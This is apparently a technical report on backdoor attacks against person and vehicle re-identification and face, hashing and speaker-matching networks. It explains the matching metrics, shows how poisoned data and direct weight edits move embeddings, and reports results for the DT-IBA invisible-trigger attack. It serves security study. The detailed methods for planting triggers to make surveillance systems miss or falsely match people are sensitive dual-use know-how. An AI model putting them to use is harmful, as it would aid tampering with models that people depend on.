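# Backdoors in person and vehicle re-identification and in joint detection-and-tracking models

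## How cameras re-identify people and vehicles, and what a backdoor is

Person re-identification (re-ID) means recognising the same person in images from different cameras, or from one camera at different times. Vehicle re-identification does the same for cars and lorries. Police, shops and traffic authorities have uses for both. Neural networks do the matching, and they can contain backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the image contains a particular pattern or object, called the trigger.

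Suppose a camera at the entrance to a railway station photographs a woman with a purple shoulder bag, and four minutes later a second camera photographs her on the platform. An operator uses the first picture to search for other sightings of her. A system without a backdoor puts the platform picture at or near the top of its results. A system with a backdoor that responds to purple bags might leave out the platform picture, or it might return pictures of a man who crossed the concourse an hour earlier. When she isn't carrying the bag, the same system matches her correctly. In *DiffPhysBA*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained re-ID networks to respond to a purple shoulder bag and tested them on photographs of volunteers with a real one.

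### From camera frame to ranked list

A detector first finds each person in the video frame and cuts out the rectangle around them, called a crop. Software then resizes all crops to the same dimensions. *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2019) builds on a widely used baseline that resizes crops to 256 by 128 pixels, which suits a standing figure. For vehicles, *FM-ReID* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 256 by 256 pixels.

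The network turns the crop into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the appearance of the person in the picture. The simplest version of Li and colleagues' network produces 768 numbers per image, and the full version produces 4,608. The individual numbers may not mean anything to a human reader. The distance between vectors matters because training, explained in the next section, pushes the network to produce nearby vectors for pictures of the same person and distant vectors for pictures of different people.

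The query is the image the operator wants to match, and the gallery is the set of stored images. The network computes an embedding for each image. *Evolution of ReID* (2025), a survey, defines the best match as the gallery image whose embedding is closest to the query's. In practice, closeness is nearly always measured by Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, or by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them. If every vector has length one, then $\|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$ and both distances rank the gallery in the same order, so the choice matters only when lengths vary. For the embedding they recommend, Luo and colleagues found that switching from Euclidean to cosine distance raised mean average precision (a score explained below) from 83.7% to 85.7% on one dataset.

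The system sorts the gallery by distance and returns a ranked list. Someone then has to look at the top of the list, or the system has to apply a cut-off, because the ranking alone doesn't give a name or a yes-or-no answer. To change the result, an attacker therefore has to move a picture's vector closer to or farther from the others.

### Why the task is open-set

An ordinary image classifier has a fixed list of answers, such as the ten digits, and every image it receives in use should belong to one of them. Re-ID is open-set, meaning that a network in a station is given images of travellers who never appeared in its training data. *Person Re-identification* (2016), an earlier survey, places the task between classification and image retrieval because the training identities are labelled, as in classification, but the test identities are new, as in retrieval.

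Training nevertheless uses classification. Luo and colleagues' baseline ends in a layer with one output for each identity in the training set, and the network is trained partly to pick the right one. These outputs can't identify anyone outside that set. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rethinking Person Re-identification from a Projection-on-Prototypes Perspective* that engineers usually discard the classifier after training and keep only the part that computes embeddings. Their own system, ProNet, instead keeps the classifier's weights as reference points. It describes a new person by similarity to each training identity, without assigning the person to any of them, and compares those descriptions.

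*Deep Learning for Person Re-identification* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2020) uses "open-set" only for searches in which the person may be missing from the gallery. The backdoor papers use it to mean that the test identities are absent from training, and the rest of this report does the same.

### Scores for matching

Rank-k accuracy is the share of queries for which at least one correct image appears in the first k places of the ranked list. Images after the first correct one do not affect it. Mean average precision (mAP) depends on the positions of all the correct images. For each correct image in a query's list, precision is the number of correct images up to and including that one, divided by its position. The mean of these values is the query's average precision, and the mean of average precision over all queries is mAP.

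An invented gallery holds fifteen images: three of Ana, three of Ben and nine of other people. The query is a new picture of Ana, first without a trigger and then with one. The network has a backdoor that should make it identify Ana as Ben when the trigger is present.

| Query | Positions of Ana's images | Positions of Ben's images | Rank-1 | Rank-10 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
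| No trigger | 2, 3, 8 | 7, 12, 15 | miss | hit | 0.51 |
| Trigger | 11, 12, 14 | 4, 6, 13 | miss | miss | 0.16 |

The first average precision is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/8) / 3. Rank-1 is a miss in both rows because a stranger is ranked first in each. Rank-10 is a hit only without the trigger, because with the trigger Ana no longer appears in the first ten places.

The main backdoor studies on person re-ID base their scores on this top-ten rule. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines benign accuracy (BA) as the share of clean queries with a correct image in the top ten, which is the same as rank-10. It defines attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered queries that return the attacker's chosen person in the top ten. Ana's triggered query counts as a success because Ben is in fourth place, even though three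 strangers rank above him. The paper's text also requires the true person to drop out of the top ten, but its published scoring procedure checks only for the chosen person, so a list with both Ana and Ben near the top would count as a success. For attacks that only aim to hide someone, the paper reports rank-10 and mAP on triggered queries, where lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

These are lenient measures. Luo and colleagues' improved baseline has a rank-1 accuracy of 94.5% and an mAP of 85.9% on Market-1501, a standard test set, while the 2022 paper reports a BA of 98.78% for an untampered network of that design. A backdoor could seriously disrupt the ordering within the top ten without changing BA. For image classification, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define ASR as the probability that the model gives a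 triggered input the attacker's label. A high ASR is easier to achieve in re-ID because the attack has ten chances to succeed, whereas a classifier gives only one answer per image.

### Scores for tracking

A tracker follows several objects through a video and gives each an identity number that should stay the same throughout. Many trackers match objects between frames using embeddings and predicted motion. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (Adžemović, 2025) describes an identity switch as two or more tracks mixing up their detections. The older summary score, multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), adds identity switches to missed and false detections, divides the total by the number of ground-truth detections, and subtracts the result from one.

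IDF1 measures how long identities stay right. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a tracking benchmark, describes the procedure: pair each predicted track with the true track it overlaps longest, one to one, and then count the detections that agree with the pairing (IDTP), the predicted ones that do not (IDFP) and the true ones left unexplained (IDFN). The score is

$$\mathrm{IDF1} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IDTP}}{2\,\mathrm{IDTP} + \mathrm{IDFP} + \mathrm{IDFN}}.$$

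Suppose two people are both in view for 100 frames. The tracker detects them in every frame but swaps their identity numbers after frame 60. That makes 120 detections with the right identity, 80 false ones and 80 missing ones, so IDF1 is 240/400, or 0.60. MOTA is 0.99 because there are only two identity switches among 200 detections. If the swap came after frame 95 instead, IDF1 would be 0.95 and MOTA would still be 0.99. Someone who judged an attack on identities by MOTA alone could easily conclude that it had no effect.

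IDF1 matches whole identities instead of going frame by frame, so it also works across cameras whose views do not overlap, as the vehicle benchmark *CityFlow* (2019) points out. A newer score, HOTA, is the geometric mean of a detection score and an association score. Association links new detections to existing tracks.

### The datasets

Three collections of pedestrian images recur in the experiments. Ye and colleagues give their sizes.

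- Market-1501 has 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras. The usual split puts 751 people in training and 750 in the test.
- DukeMTMC-reID has 36,411 images from eight cameras, with 702 people in training and 702 in the test. It derives from DukeMTMC, a tracking dataset that *Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking by Hierarchical Clustering* (2017) describes as 85 minutes of video from eight outdoor cameras.
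- MSMT17 is the largest and hardest, with 126,441 images of 4,101 people from fifteen cameras.

Networks now do well on all three. In 2026, Li and colleagues reported rank-1 accuracies of 96.1% on Market-1501, 92.2% on DukeMTMC-reID and 91.3% on MSMT17. Ye and colleagues cite a human accuracy of about 93.5% on Market-1501. Li and colleagues' method also reaches 98.3% on VeRi-776, a standard vehicle dataset, so vehicles are no harder than people, at least on the benchmarks.

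Re-identification models can be much less accurate at sites they weren't trained on. When Luo and colleagues trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC-reID, their best rank-1 accuracy was 41.4%, compared with 86.4% when they trained on Duke images. An operator therefore needs training images that resemble the site, but labelling those by hand is slow and expensive. Operators may be tempted to buy or download images instead, which gives an outsider a chance to tamper with the training data.

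### The BadNets recipe

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the classic way to plant a backdoor in a classifier. The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps a small pattern on copies of them, relabels the copies with the answer the pattern should produce, and adds them to the training set. Training then proceeds much as usual. Because the pattern always appears with the chosen label, the network learns to predict that label from the pattern while also learning the intended task.

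BadNets tested the attack on handwritten digits, with a trigger as small as one bright pixel in a corner. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. When the aim was to turn one digit into another, the model failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of images with the trigger. The attack still worked at a poisoning rate (the share of training data that is altered) of 10%. BadNets is dirty-label poisoning, because the altered images carry wrong labels. In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct, so a person checking them finds nothing wrong.

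The second experiment used photographs of American road signs and triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The networks classified 90% to 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. However, with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer might have noticed by checking each class separately. The trigger also worked outdoors on a real stop sign with a real yellow note, but this test used only one sign, near the researchers' office.

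The third experiment matters most for re-ID. Gu and colleagues took a tampered network for American signs, replaced its final layers and retrained them on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a network from an untampered source scored 70.2% on triggered signs. The earlier layers had kept groups of artificial neurons that fired only when the trigger was in the picture. Discarding a re-ID network's classifier is similar, and there is no reason to expect it to remove a backdoor in the earlier layers. But the backdoor had become less precise after retraining, lowering accuracy without producing an answer the attacker had chosen. A re-ID attacker has the same difficulty, because the labels available for poisoning belong to training identities, which mostly don't include the people worth impersonating.

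A backdoor is a change made to the model before the attack, and the attacker can pick a trigger as ordinary as a sticker or a bag. Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model no one has tampered with gets them wrong.

### What an attacker can want, and where the attacker stands

In evasion, the system fails to match a person or vehicle to their own earlier images, like the woman who vanished after the station entrance. The trigger only has to push her embedding away from those of her other images, in any direction. In a forced match, which many papers call impersonation, the trigger has to move the embedding close to those of one particular person. This requirement is much stricter, so a high score for evasion is weak evidence that an attack can force a match. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification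 with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) draws the same distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks, but it also uses "evasion" for any attack that alters inputs at the time of use, as security writing often does. Here, "evasion" always means the failure to match.

An identity swap occurs in tracking, when two people cross in front of a camera and the tracker gives each the other's identity number. The tracker then attaches everything it has recorded about one person to the other. Identity switches also happen by accident, in crowds or when someone passes behind a pillar, so an experiment has to show more of them with the trigger than without it.

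Attackers also differ in what they control. A supplier of data can add altered images to a dataset that others will train on, but does not control the training. Both papers by Sun and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, with no access to the victim's network design or training loss. A supplier of weights offers a trained network for download. This attacker may have trained it on poisoned data or edited the weights directly, and Abbasi and colleagues note that direct editing may leave no clear sign in the training data. A controller of training is a contractor whom the user pays to train the network. Gu and colleagues let this attacker add images, change the learning settings or even set weights by hand, as long as the network passes the user's accuracy test on images the attacker has not seen.

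After the backdoor is planted, the trigger must still reach the network. If the trigger is a faint pattern of pixels, someone has to alter the image after the camera captures it. In *DiffPhysBA*, Sun and colleagues argue that outsiders normally can't access a surveillance system's video stream, so they assume an attacker who cannot edit it and can only walk past the camera with the bag.

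## How poisoning changes an embedding space

A re-ID network learns which vector to assign to each picture by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the labels. After each batch of training pictures, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. An attacker who only supplies pictures can influence the network solely through these adjustments, so lowering the loss on the altered pictures must bring the wrong vectors together.

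### One poisoned picture under two losses

Re-ID networks commonly train on two losses at once, as Luo and colleagues' baseline does. Identity cross-entropy is computed from the output of a classifier that engineers later discard, while triplet loss compares embeddings directly. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a training picture of Carla and labels it as Dev, another person in the training set.

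For cross-entropy, the classifier holds one weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ for each training identity $k$. It takes the dot product of each weight vector with the picture's embedding $\mathbf{f}$ and turns the results into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{f})}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{f})}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{ID}} = -\ln p_y,$$

where $y$ is the identity on the label. Say the network currently gives the picture a probability of 0.90 for Carla, 0.02 for Dev and 0.08 for everyone else together. With the correct label, the loss would be −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. With the false label it is −ln 0.02, or 3.91.

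A gradient descent step on the loss moves the embedding towards $\mathbf{w}_y$ with strength $1-p_y$ and away from every other $\mathbf{w}_k$ with strength $p_k$. Here the embedding moves towards Dev's weights with strength 0.98 and away from Carla's with strength 0.90. The step also moves Dev's weights towards the embedding.

Clean pictures of Carla are still labeled as Carla, so they counteract the poisoned pictures. As in BadNets, the network can fit both the correct and the poisoned labels by associating the trigger with Dev.

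Triplet loss takes three pictures: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ with the same label, and a negative $n$ with a different one. With $d$ for the distance between embeddings and $m$ for a fixed margin,

$$L_{\mathrm{tri}} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\bigr).$$

Suppose the triggered picture is the anchor and the margin is 0.3. The picture shows Carla but is labeled as Dev, so the positive is a clean picture of Dev, at a distance of 0.9, and the negative is a clean picture of Carla, at 0.2. The loss is 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0. Training moves the triggered picture and Dev's closer together and moves the triggered picture and Carla's apart. It stops once Dev's is closer by at least the margin, for example at 0.4 with Carla's at 0.7. With the correct label, the positive and negative would trade places. Because 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.3 is below zero, the loss would be zero and this triplet would not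 change the model.

The outcome also depends on which positive the software selects. If the positive is another triggered picture labelled as Dev, the two may be only 0.1 apart. With Carla's picture at 0.5, the loss is then zero, so training does not move the triggered pictures towards Dev's clean ones. Many re-ID systems use the farthest positive in each batch, which would usually be a clean picture of Dev if the batch contains one.

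### Why a matcher is harder to fool than a classifier

A classifier only needs the right weight vector to produce the largest score. In a hypothetical example, each embedding has three numbers that reflect, in order, Dev's looks, the trigger and Carla's looks. After poisoning, Dev's weight vector is (8, 8, 0) and Carla's is (0, 0, 8).

| Picture | Embedding | Score for Dev | Score for Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
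| Dev, clean | (1, 0, 0) | 8 | 0 |
| Carla, clean | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 8 |
| Carla with the trigger | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 6.4 | 4.8 |

The classifier assigns the triggered picture to Dev with a probability of 0.83, so the attack on the classifier has worked. The trigger has moved the picture's embedding across a decision boundary, but not close to Dev's embedding. The triggered picture's cosine similarity is 0 to Dev's clean picture and 0.6 to Carla's. Once the engineers discard the classifier and rank pictures by similarity, Carla's clean picture comes first.

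In image retrieval by deep hashing, a network converts each picture into a short string of bits, and the system ranks its database by how many bits differ from the query's. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *BadHash* that a targeted attack on such a system must move triggered pictures into the target's own cluster. In a backdoored classifier, by their account, triggered pictures form a separate cluster, and the decision boundary shifts so that this cluster counts as the target class.

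Their main measure is t-MAP, the mean average precision calculated as if the attacker's target class were the correct answer. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by subject, a BadNets attack with a white square reached a t-MAP of 0.517, and their own attack reached 0.912. They also plotted the hash codes of bird pictures after an older clean-label attack aimed at the class "spider". The plot is poor evidence for a separate cluster because that attack failed, leaving the triggered birds roughly where the clean birds were.

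Ordinary poisoning does not always fall short of the target. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning*, measured a t-MAP of 99.8% for dirty-label BadNets on ImageNet, at the same 5% poisoning rate. Their loss compares pairs of pictures and, like triplet loss, pulls triggered pictures towards clean ones with the same label. This may explain part of the difference from Hu and colleagues' result, but the hashing method in Hu and colleagues' comparison also packs each class tightly. The code lengths differed too, and neither paper isolates the cause. A re-ID network with a triplet loss could plausibly behave either way.

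### One triggered query and four galleries

Suppose Ana, from the invented gallery in the previous section, walks past a camera while carrying the attacker's trigger, which is meant to make the model match her to Ben. Her picture has a similarity of 0.35 to clean pictures of herself, 0.55 to clean pictures of Ben and 0.90 to other pictures with the trigger. The gallery also holds a few hundred strangers without the trigger. A dozen of them have a similarity of about 0.40 to her picture, and the rest are lower.

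| Gallery, besides the strangers | Top of the list | Outcome by ranking | Outcome with a cut-off of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, clean | Strangers, 0.40 | Evasion | Evasion |
| Ana and Ben, clean | Ben, 0.55 | Forced match to Ben | Evasion |
| Ana and Ben, clean; Cem with the trigger | Cem, 0.90 | Match between trigger wearers | Match between trigger wearers |
| Ana and Ben, clean; Cem and Ana with the trigger | Cem and Ana, 0.90 | One correct match and one false | One correct match and one false |

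The network and the query are the same in every row. In the first row, Ana drops out of the top ten because twelve strangers rank above her. In a small gallery with no stranger scoring above 0.35, she would still come first and the attack would fail. The forced match in the second row succeeds only in a system that acts on the ranking, because its score of 0.55 is below the cut-off.

In Cem's row, Ben is still in second place, so the query counts as a successful forced match under the top-ten rule. If the gallery held ten or more triggered pictures, Ben would drop out of the top ten and the same attack would count as a failure.

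The last row applies to the woman at the railway station if she carries her purple bag past both cameras. When triggered pictures cluster together, the system can match her two pictures to each other and to pictures of other people with such a bag. This kind of evasion works best when only one of the two pictures contains the trigger.

### Trigger wearers who match each other

The best measurements of a trigger cluster come from face recognition. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested backdoors in complete face recognition systems. In their main attack, an accomplice registers with the system while wearing the trigger, and anyone who later wears it can pass as the accomplice. They added the trigger to 5% of the training faces and relabelled them as one person. Across five network designs, pairs of different people who both had the trigger matched 100% of the time or close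 to it.

A second attack, which needed no accomplice, was meant to make a triggered face match many clean faces. It succeeded at most 15.2% of the time, and its success rates were highest in the networks that had learned their ordinary task worst.

In one version of the second attack, Le Roux and colleagues shuffled the labels of the triggered faces at random, so the labels did not tie those faces to any one person. The resulting networks still matched pairs of triggered faces 95.5% to 100% of the time. This is probably because no label is correct for a triggered face more often than chance, so a network does best in training by producing the same output for every triggered face, favoring no identity, whoever's face it is.

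The 15.2% comes from an attack spread over many identities, so it does not measure the success rate of a forced match to one chosen person. The main attack's success rate counts only matches between two triggered faces. The experiments therefore show that a trigger can bring its wearers close together in the embedding space, but not how close they come to the clean pictures of the person named on the poisoned labels.

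The trigger cluster probably also forms in whole-body re-ID networks. Face networks train on variants of identity cross-entropy that require the correct identity to score higher than the others by a margin, and the mechanism does not depend on the picture showing a face. Triplet loss may weaken the clustering when it compares triggered pictures with clean ones. A re-ID experiment can check for the cluster only if some gallery pictures contain the trigger.

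Other findings from the same study transfer less well:

- **Poisoning rate.** The backdoor still worked in at least 99.5% of pairs at a rate of 0.05%, and in at most 4.2% at 0.01%. Le Roux and colleagues think the network forgets the trigger when too many batches pass without it. Their training set, MS1MV2, has about 5.8 million faces, so 0.05% is some 2,900 pictures. The same share of the 12,936 training pictures in Market-1501 would be about six, which might well be too few.
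- **The liveness check.** Many face systems try to reject printed photographs and replayed videos. In one complete system, this check let through only about a fifth of the faces with a small patch as the trigger, and it cut the attack's success from 97.8% to 19.8%. Re-ID systems don't normally have a liveness check, so the lower figure is no comfort to their operators.
- **Physical triggers.** With a beige sticky note held up to the camera, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time when both pictures came from the same day, and about 20% of the time across two days. Only ten people took part. The researchers put the drop down to changed conditions such as lighting, which also differ from one surveillance camera to the next.

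Studies disagree somewhat about whether poisoned data is enough. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found that attacks designed for classifiers perform poorly in open-set face recognition, and they proposed a special training loss to make them work, which would require control over training. Le Roux and colleagues later obtained their near-perfect rates by altering only pictures and labels, so control over training helps but isn't always necessary.

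### Moving pictures into the target's cluster

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target. Training pulls these pictures towards the target's cluster because they share a label and a subject with the clean ones. But the network can recognise the target without using the trigger. Once it does, a triggered picture produces almost no loss, so the network learns almost nothing about the trigger from it.

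Gao and colleagues dealt with this by making faint changes to each target picture before adding the trigger. They chose the changes to scatter the pictures' hash codes away from one another and from the rest of their class. The trigger was then the one thing the pictures still had in common, so the network had to rely on it to give them similar codes again. The attack altered 60 pictures in a training set of about 10,000.

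On ImageNet with 48-bit codes, the full method gave a t-MAP of 74.7%, compared with 54.8% for the trigger without the faint changes. Retrieval accuracy on clean pictures barely changed, from 68.1% to 68.3%. The trigger already gave a t-MAP of 19.2% on an untampered network, because the researchers had optimised it to make such a network's output resemble that for the target class. Part of the effect therefore came from the trigger acting as an adversarial example, not from the backdoor.

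*BadHash* uses a generative network to change each picture faintly and in a different way, so that no fixed pattern appears in the data. The generator learns to push each picture's hash code towards the centre of a chosen class. With 64-bit codes and less than 1% of the training data poisoned, average t-MAP ranged from 0.55 to 0.89 depending on the dataset and the hashing method.

Hu and colleagues also tested triggered queries from subject categories that had not appeared in training, and the attack still worked. But the target was a training class, and a forced match in re-ID usually needs a target that is also from outside the training data. The high t-MAP scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the attack could force matches in re-ID.

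Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *DarkHash*, showed that an attacker doesn't need the training data either. They started from a finished network and prepared 2,000 unrelated pictures, 10% of them with a trigger. They kept the early layers fixed and retrained the later ones with three aims:

1. Clean pictures should keep the embeddings they had before.
2. Triggered pictures should move to the average embedding of one class among the unrelated pictures.
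3. The neighbours of each triggered picture should move there too, so that the whole top of the ranked list changes and not just the first result.

Average t-MAP over 120 combinations of dataset, network and code length was above 80%. Even when the 2,000 pictures were random noise, it was between 43% and 61%. However, Zhou and colleagues did not choose the target class in advance. They first ran 100 triggered test pictures to see which class the victim's system returned, then scored the attack against that class. In re-ID, this resembles evasion combined with a match to whoever is nearby in the embedding space.

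Pushing triggered pictures away from their original classes without giving them a target also made them cluster, as the faces with shuffled labels did. Since the method needs only a downloaded network and unrelated photographs, a supplier of re-ID weights could plausibly use it for evasion.

### Aiming at someone the network has never seen

Speaker verification has the same open-set problem as re-ID. A customer registers a voice that was not in the training data, and the system later accepts a caller if the embedding of the new recording is similar enough to the registered one. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, first tried adding a single trigger to recordings of all the training speakers. The training loss counteracts such a trigger because it separates the speakers' embeddings, while the trigger draws them together.

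In three of four tests, the single trigger succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. In the fourth it succeeded 99.5% of the time, but the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates rose from 12.0% to 21.1%. A buyer who tested the network would probably have noticed that it had become much worse at telling speakers apart.

Zhai and colleagues then divided the training speakers into 20 groups with similar voices and gave each group its own trigger, a faint tone at a particular frequency. They poisoned 15% of the data. To attack an unknown customer, they played all 20 tones in turn, and the attack succeeded if the system accepted any one of them. This worked for 45.0% to 63.5% of registrations, while the error rate on ordinary speech rose by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points.

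The idea should transfer to re-ID, since people also fall into groups by appearance, but the success rates should be lower. The original attack could try several tones in a row, whereas a pedestrian can't walk past the same camera with twenty different bags in quick succession. If exactly one tone had worked for each customer the attack succeeded against, a single tone picked at random would have succeeded at most about 3% of the time.

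An attacker who knows the target can choose a trigger to match. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted up to 50 triggers, each a clicking sound tied to one training speaker. To impersonate someone outside the training data, they used the click for the most similar training speaker. The attack succeeded up to 90% of the time when the two voices were very similar, and less often for other pairs.

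This is the most promising of these ways to force a match in re-ID. Whole-body embeddings depend heavily on clothing, so an attacker could probably find someone in a public dataset who resembles the target on a given day, though the resemblance might be lost if the target wears a different coat. Sun and colleagues' attack instead encodes the chosen identity in an invisible trigger.

### Editing the weights directly

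A supplier of weights can shape the embeddings directly, rather than through a poisoned dataset. In *Backdoor Learning on Siamese Networks Using Physical Triggers*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used the face recognition network FaceNet in a Siamese arrangement, where the same network processes two pictures and the system compares their embeddings. They retrained only its last linear layer on two tasks, one that preserved the embeddings of clean faces and one that made the network respond to a physical trigger. They report a 99% success rate and a 0.001% loss in accuracy on clean faces.

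Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, dispensed with training altogether. They also dispensed with the trigger: their edit affects every natural photograph of the people the attacker has selected. Its main tool is projection, which removes one direction from the embedding space. For a unit vector $\mathbf{x}$,

$$P_{\mathbf{x}}\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{x}.$$

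To hide a person, the attacker averages the embeddings of some pictures of that person and uses the direction of the average as $\mathbf{x}$. Suppose each picture's embedding is $0.8\,\mathbf{x} + 0.6\,\mathbf{r}$, where the unit vector $\mathbf{r}$ represents details specific to that picture, such as pose and light. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the $\mathbf{r}$ vectors of different pictures are nearly perpendicular, so two pictures of the person have a similarity of about 0.8², or 0.64. The projection removes the shared $\mathbf{x}$ component and leaves only the $\mathbf{r}$ vectors. The similarity then falls to about zero, and the system treats each picture as a different person.

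The edit barely changes other people's embeddings. FaceNet's embeddings have 512 dimensions, and removing one reduces a random vector's squared length by 1/512 on average.

To merge two people, the attacker projects along the difference between their average directions, $\mathbf{x}_1-\mathbf{x}_2$, which moves both averages to their midpoint. If the two directions were perpendicular and the pictures had the same make-up as before, the similarity between a picture of one person and a picture of the other would rise from 0 to about 0.47. That may still be below the system's cut-off, because the midpoint is closer to the origin than the original averages were, which gives the picture-specific parts more weight. Zehavi and colleagues correct this by stretching the space along the merged direction, here by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which raises the similarity to 0.64, the same as for two pictures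 of one person.

Projection and stretching are linear operations, so the attacker can multiply them into the network's last weight matrix without adding a layer. The only data the edit needs is pictures of the selected people. When the researchers hid ten celebrities one at a time, the network failed to match two pictures of the same celebrity between 97.02% and 98.31% of the time. Hiding all ten in one network lowered the success rate for each by at most 1.01%. When they merged Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson, the network matched pictures of one to pictures of the other 98.47% of the time. In most experiments, accuracy on everyone else fell by less than 0.05%.

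The geometry applies to any matcher whose embeddings form narrow, well-separated clusters, including a good re-ID network. But a re-ID network may have no existing layer where an attacker can hide the edit. Luo and colleagues' baseline produces its embedding by averaging image features and passing them through a normalisation layer that, in use, only rescales and shifts each number separately. That layer can't express a general projection, so the attacker would have to add a matrix, which a careful buyer could spot. Re-ID networks that end in an ordinary linear layer would be easier to edit.

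Clothing also limits what the edit could do. A face network places pictures of a person taken years apart in the same cluster, while a re-ID network may move the same person to a different position after a change of clothes. An edit based on one day's pictures would probably hide or merge the outfit rather than the person, and it could affect strangers in similar clothes.

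## Invisible triggers that encode a chosen identity

When an attacker wants a picture of one person to match another person, the training data will rarely include either of them. Sun and colleagues designed their Dynamic Triggers Invisible Backdoor Attack (DT-IBA) for this case (preprint 2022; revised version in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, 2023). DT-IBA compresses a photograph of the target into a short code and hides that code, rather than a fixed trigger, in the picture that should produce the false match.

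### A target outside the training data

Backdoor attacks on classifiers are usually all-to-one or all-to-all. In an all-to-one attack, the attacker wants the model to give every triggered image the same label. In an all-to-all attack, the target label depends on the image's true label. It is often the next label on the list, so a triggered image of a 3 is classified as a 4, and a 9 as a 0. In both cases, the attacker chooses the target labels before training, from the labels the model will learn.

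An attacker can also fix the target in advance in a network that produces embeddings. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) describes a face recognition network with a backdoor for one pair of people, Bruce Lee and Rowan Atkinson, whom the attacker had to choose when planting it. When Lee appears with a checkerboard pattern, the network produces an embedding close to Atkinson's and far from the one it produces for Lee without the pattern.

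Sun and colleagues call their scenario all-to-unknown, meaning that the attacker wants a picture of anyone to match any chosen target, including people the network has never seen. No fixed trigger can do this, because training can't link a pattern to someone who isn't in the data. The trigger has to contain a description of the target, and the network has to learn to use such descriptions even for people it wasn't trained on.

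### Hiding a person in 128 bits

Suppose the attacker wants a picture of Ana to match Ben, and neither of them is in the training data. The attacker feeds a reference photograph of Ben to an "identity hashing network", which extracts features with ResNet-101, a standard image network, and reduces them to a 128-bit code. The attacker trains this network without using the victim's re-ID network. The training uses a triplet loss and the related circle loss, so two photographs of Ben should produce similar codes.

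The next step is steganography, the hiding of a message inside an image. DT-IBA adapts StegaStamp, a neural network designed to hide web links in printed photographs. The network spreads Ben's 128-bit code over a grid the size of Ana's picture, then combines the grid with the picture to produce a new one that looks almost the same. Training penalises both visible changes to the picture and errors in the bits that a decoder recovers from it. The pattern of faint pixel changes depends on both Ana's picture and Ben's code, so no single pattern repeats across the dataset.

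To plant the backdoor, the attacker hides the codes of some people in the training set in pictures of others. Suppose Carla is identity 12 and Dev is identity 13. The attacker hides Dev's code in some of Carla's pictures and labels those pictures as Dev. Every altered picture shows an even-numbered person but has the code and label of an odd-numbered one. The victim trains on these pictures together with clean ones. Market-1501 has 751 training identities, so the training pictures include codes for about 375 targets.

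The network could learn two different rules from this. The first is to place a triggered picture near ordinary pictures of the person its code describes, so that Ben's code moves Ana's picture close to pictures of Ben. The second is to group pictures that carry the same code. A network could fit the training labels by memorising which of the 375 codes goes with which identity. It would then treat Ben's code as an unfamiliar pattern that makes pictures alike, without using any information about what Ben looks like. Only the first rule would let a search with Ana's triggered picture return a clean picture of Ben.

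### What the attack achieved

Sun and colleagues tested six re-ID methods at a poisoning rate of about 37.5%. BoT is the baseline by Luo and colleagues. The results below are for ResNet-50 versions, except for HRNet-18, which has its own design. All figures are percentages, and the BA of the same network without a backdoor is in brackets. The rank-10 columns are for triggered queries, so a low figure means that the network rarely finds the person in the picture among its top ten results.

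| Method | Market-1501: BA | ASR | Rank-10 | DukeMTMC-reID: BA | ASR | Rank-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastReID | 98.10 (98.99) | 97.98 | 1.07 | 96.10 (96.77) | 92.77 | 0.27 |
| BoT | 98.72 (98.78) | 99.91 | 0.15 | 95.47 (95.92) | 93.36 | 0.58 |
| AGW | 98.99 (98.63) | 99.91 | 0.15 | 95.92 (95.47) | 93.36 | 0.18 |
| MGN | 97.71 (98.72) | 99.91 | 0.15 | 93.09 (93.77) | 86.31 | 0.54 |
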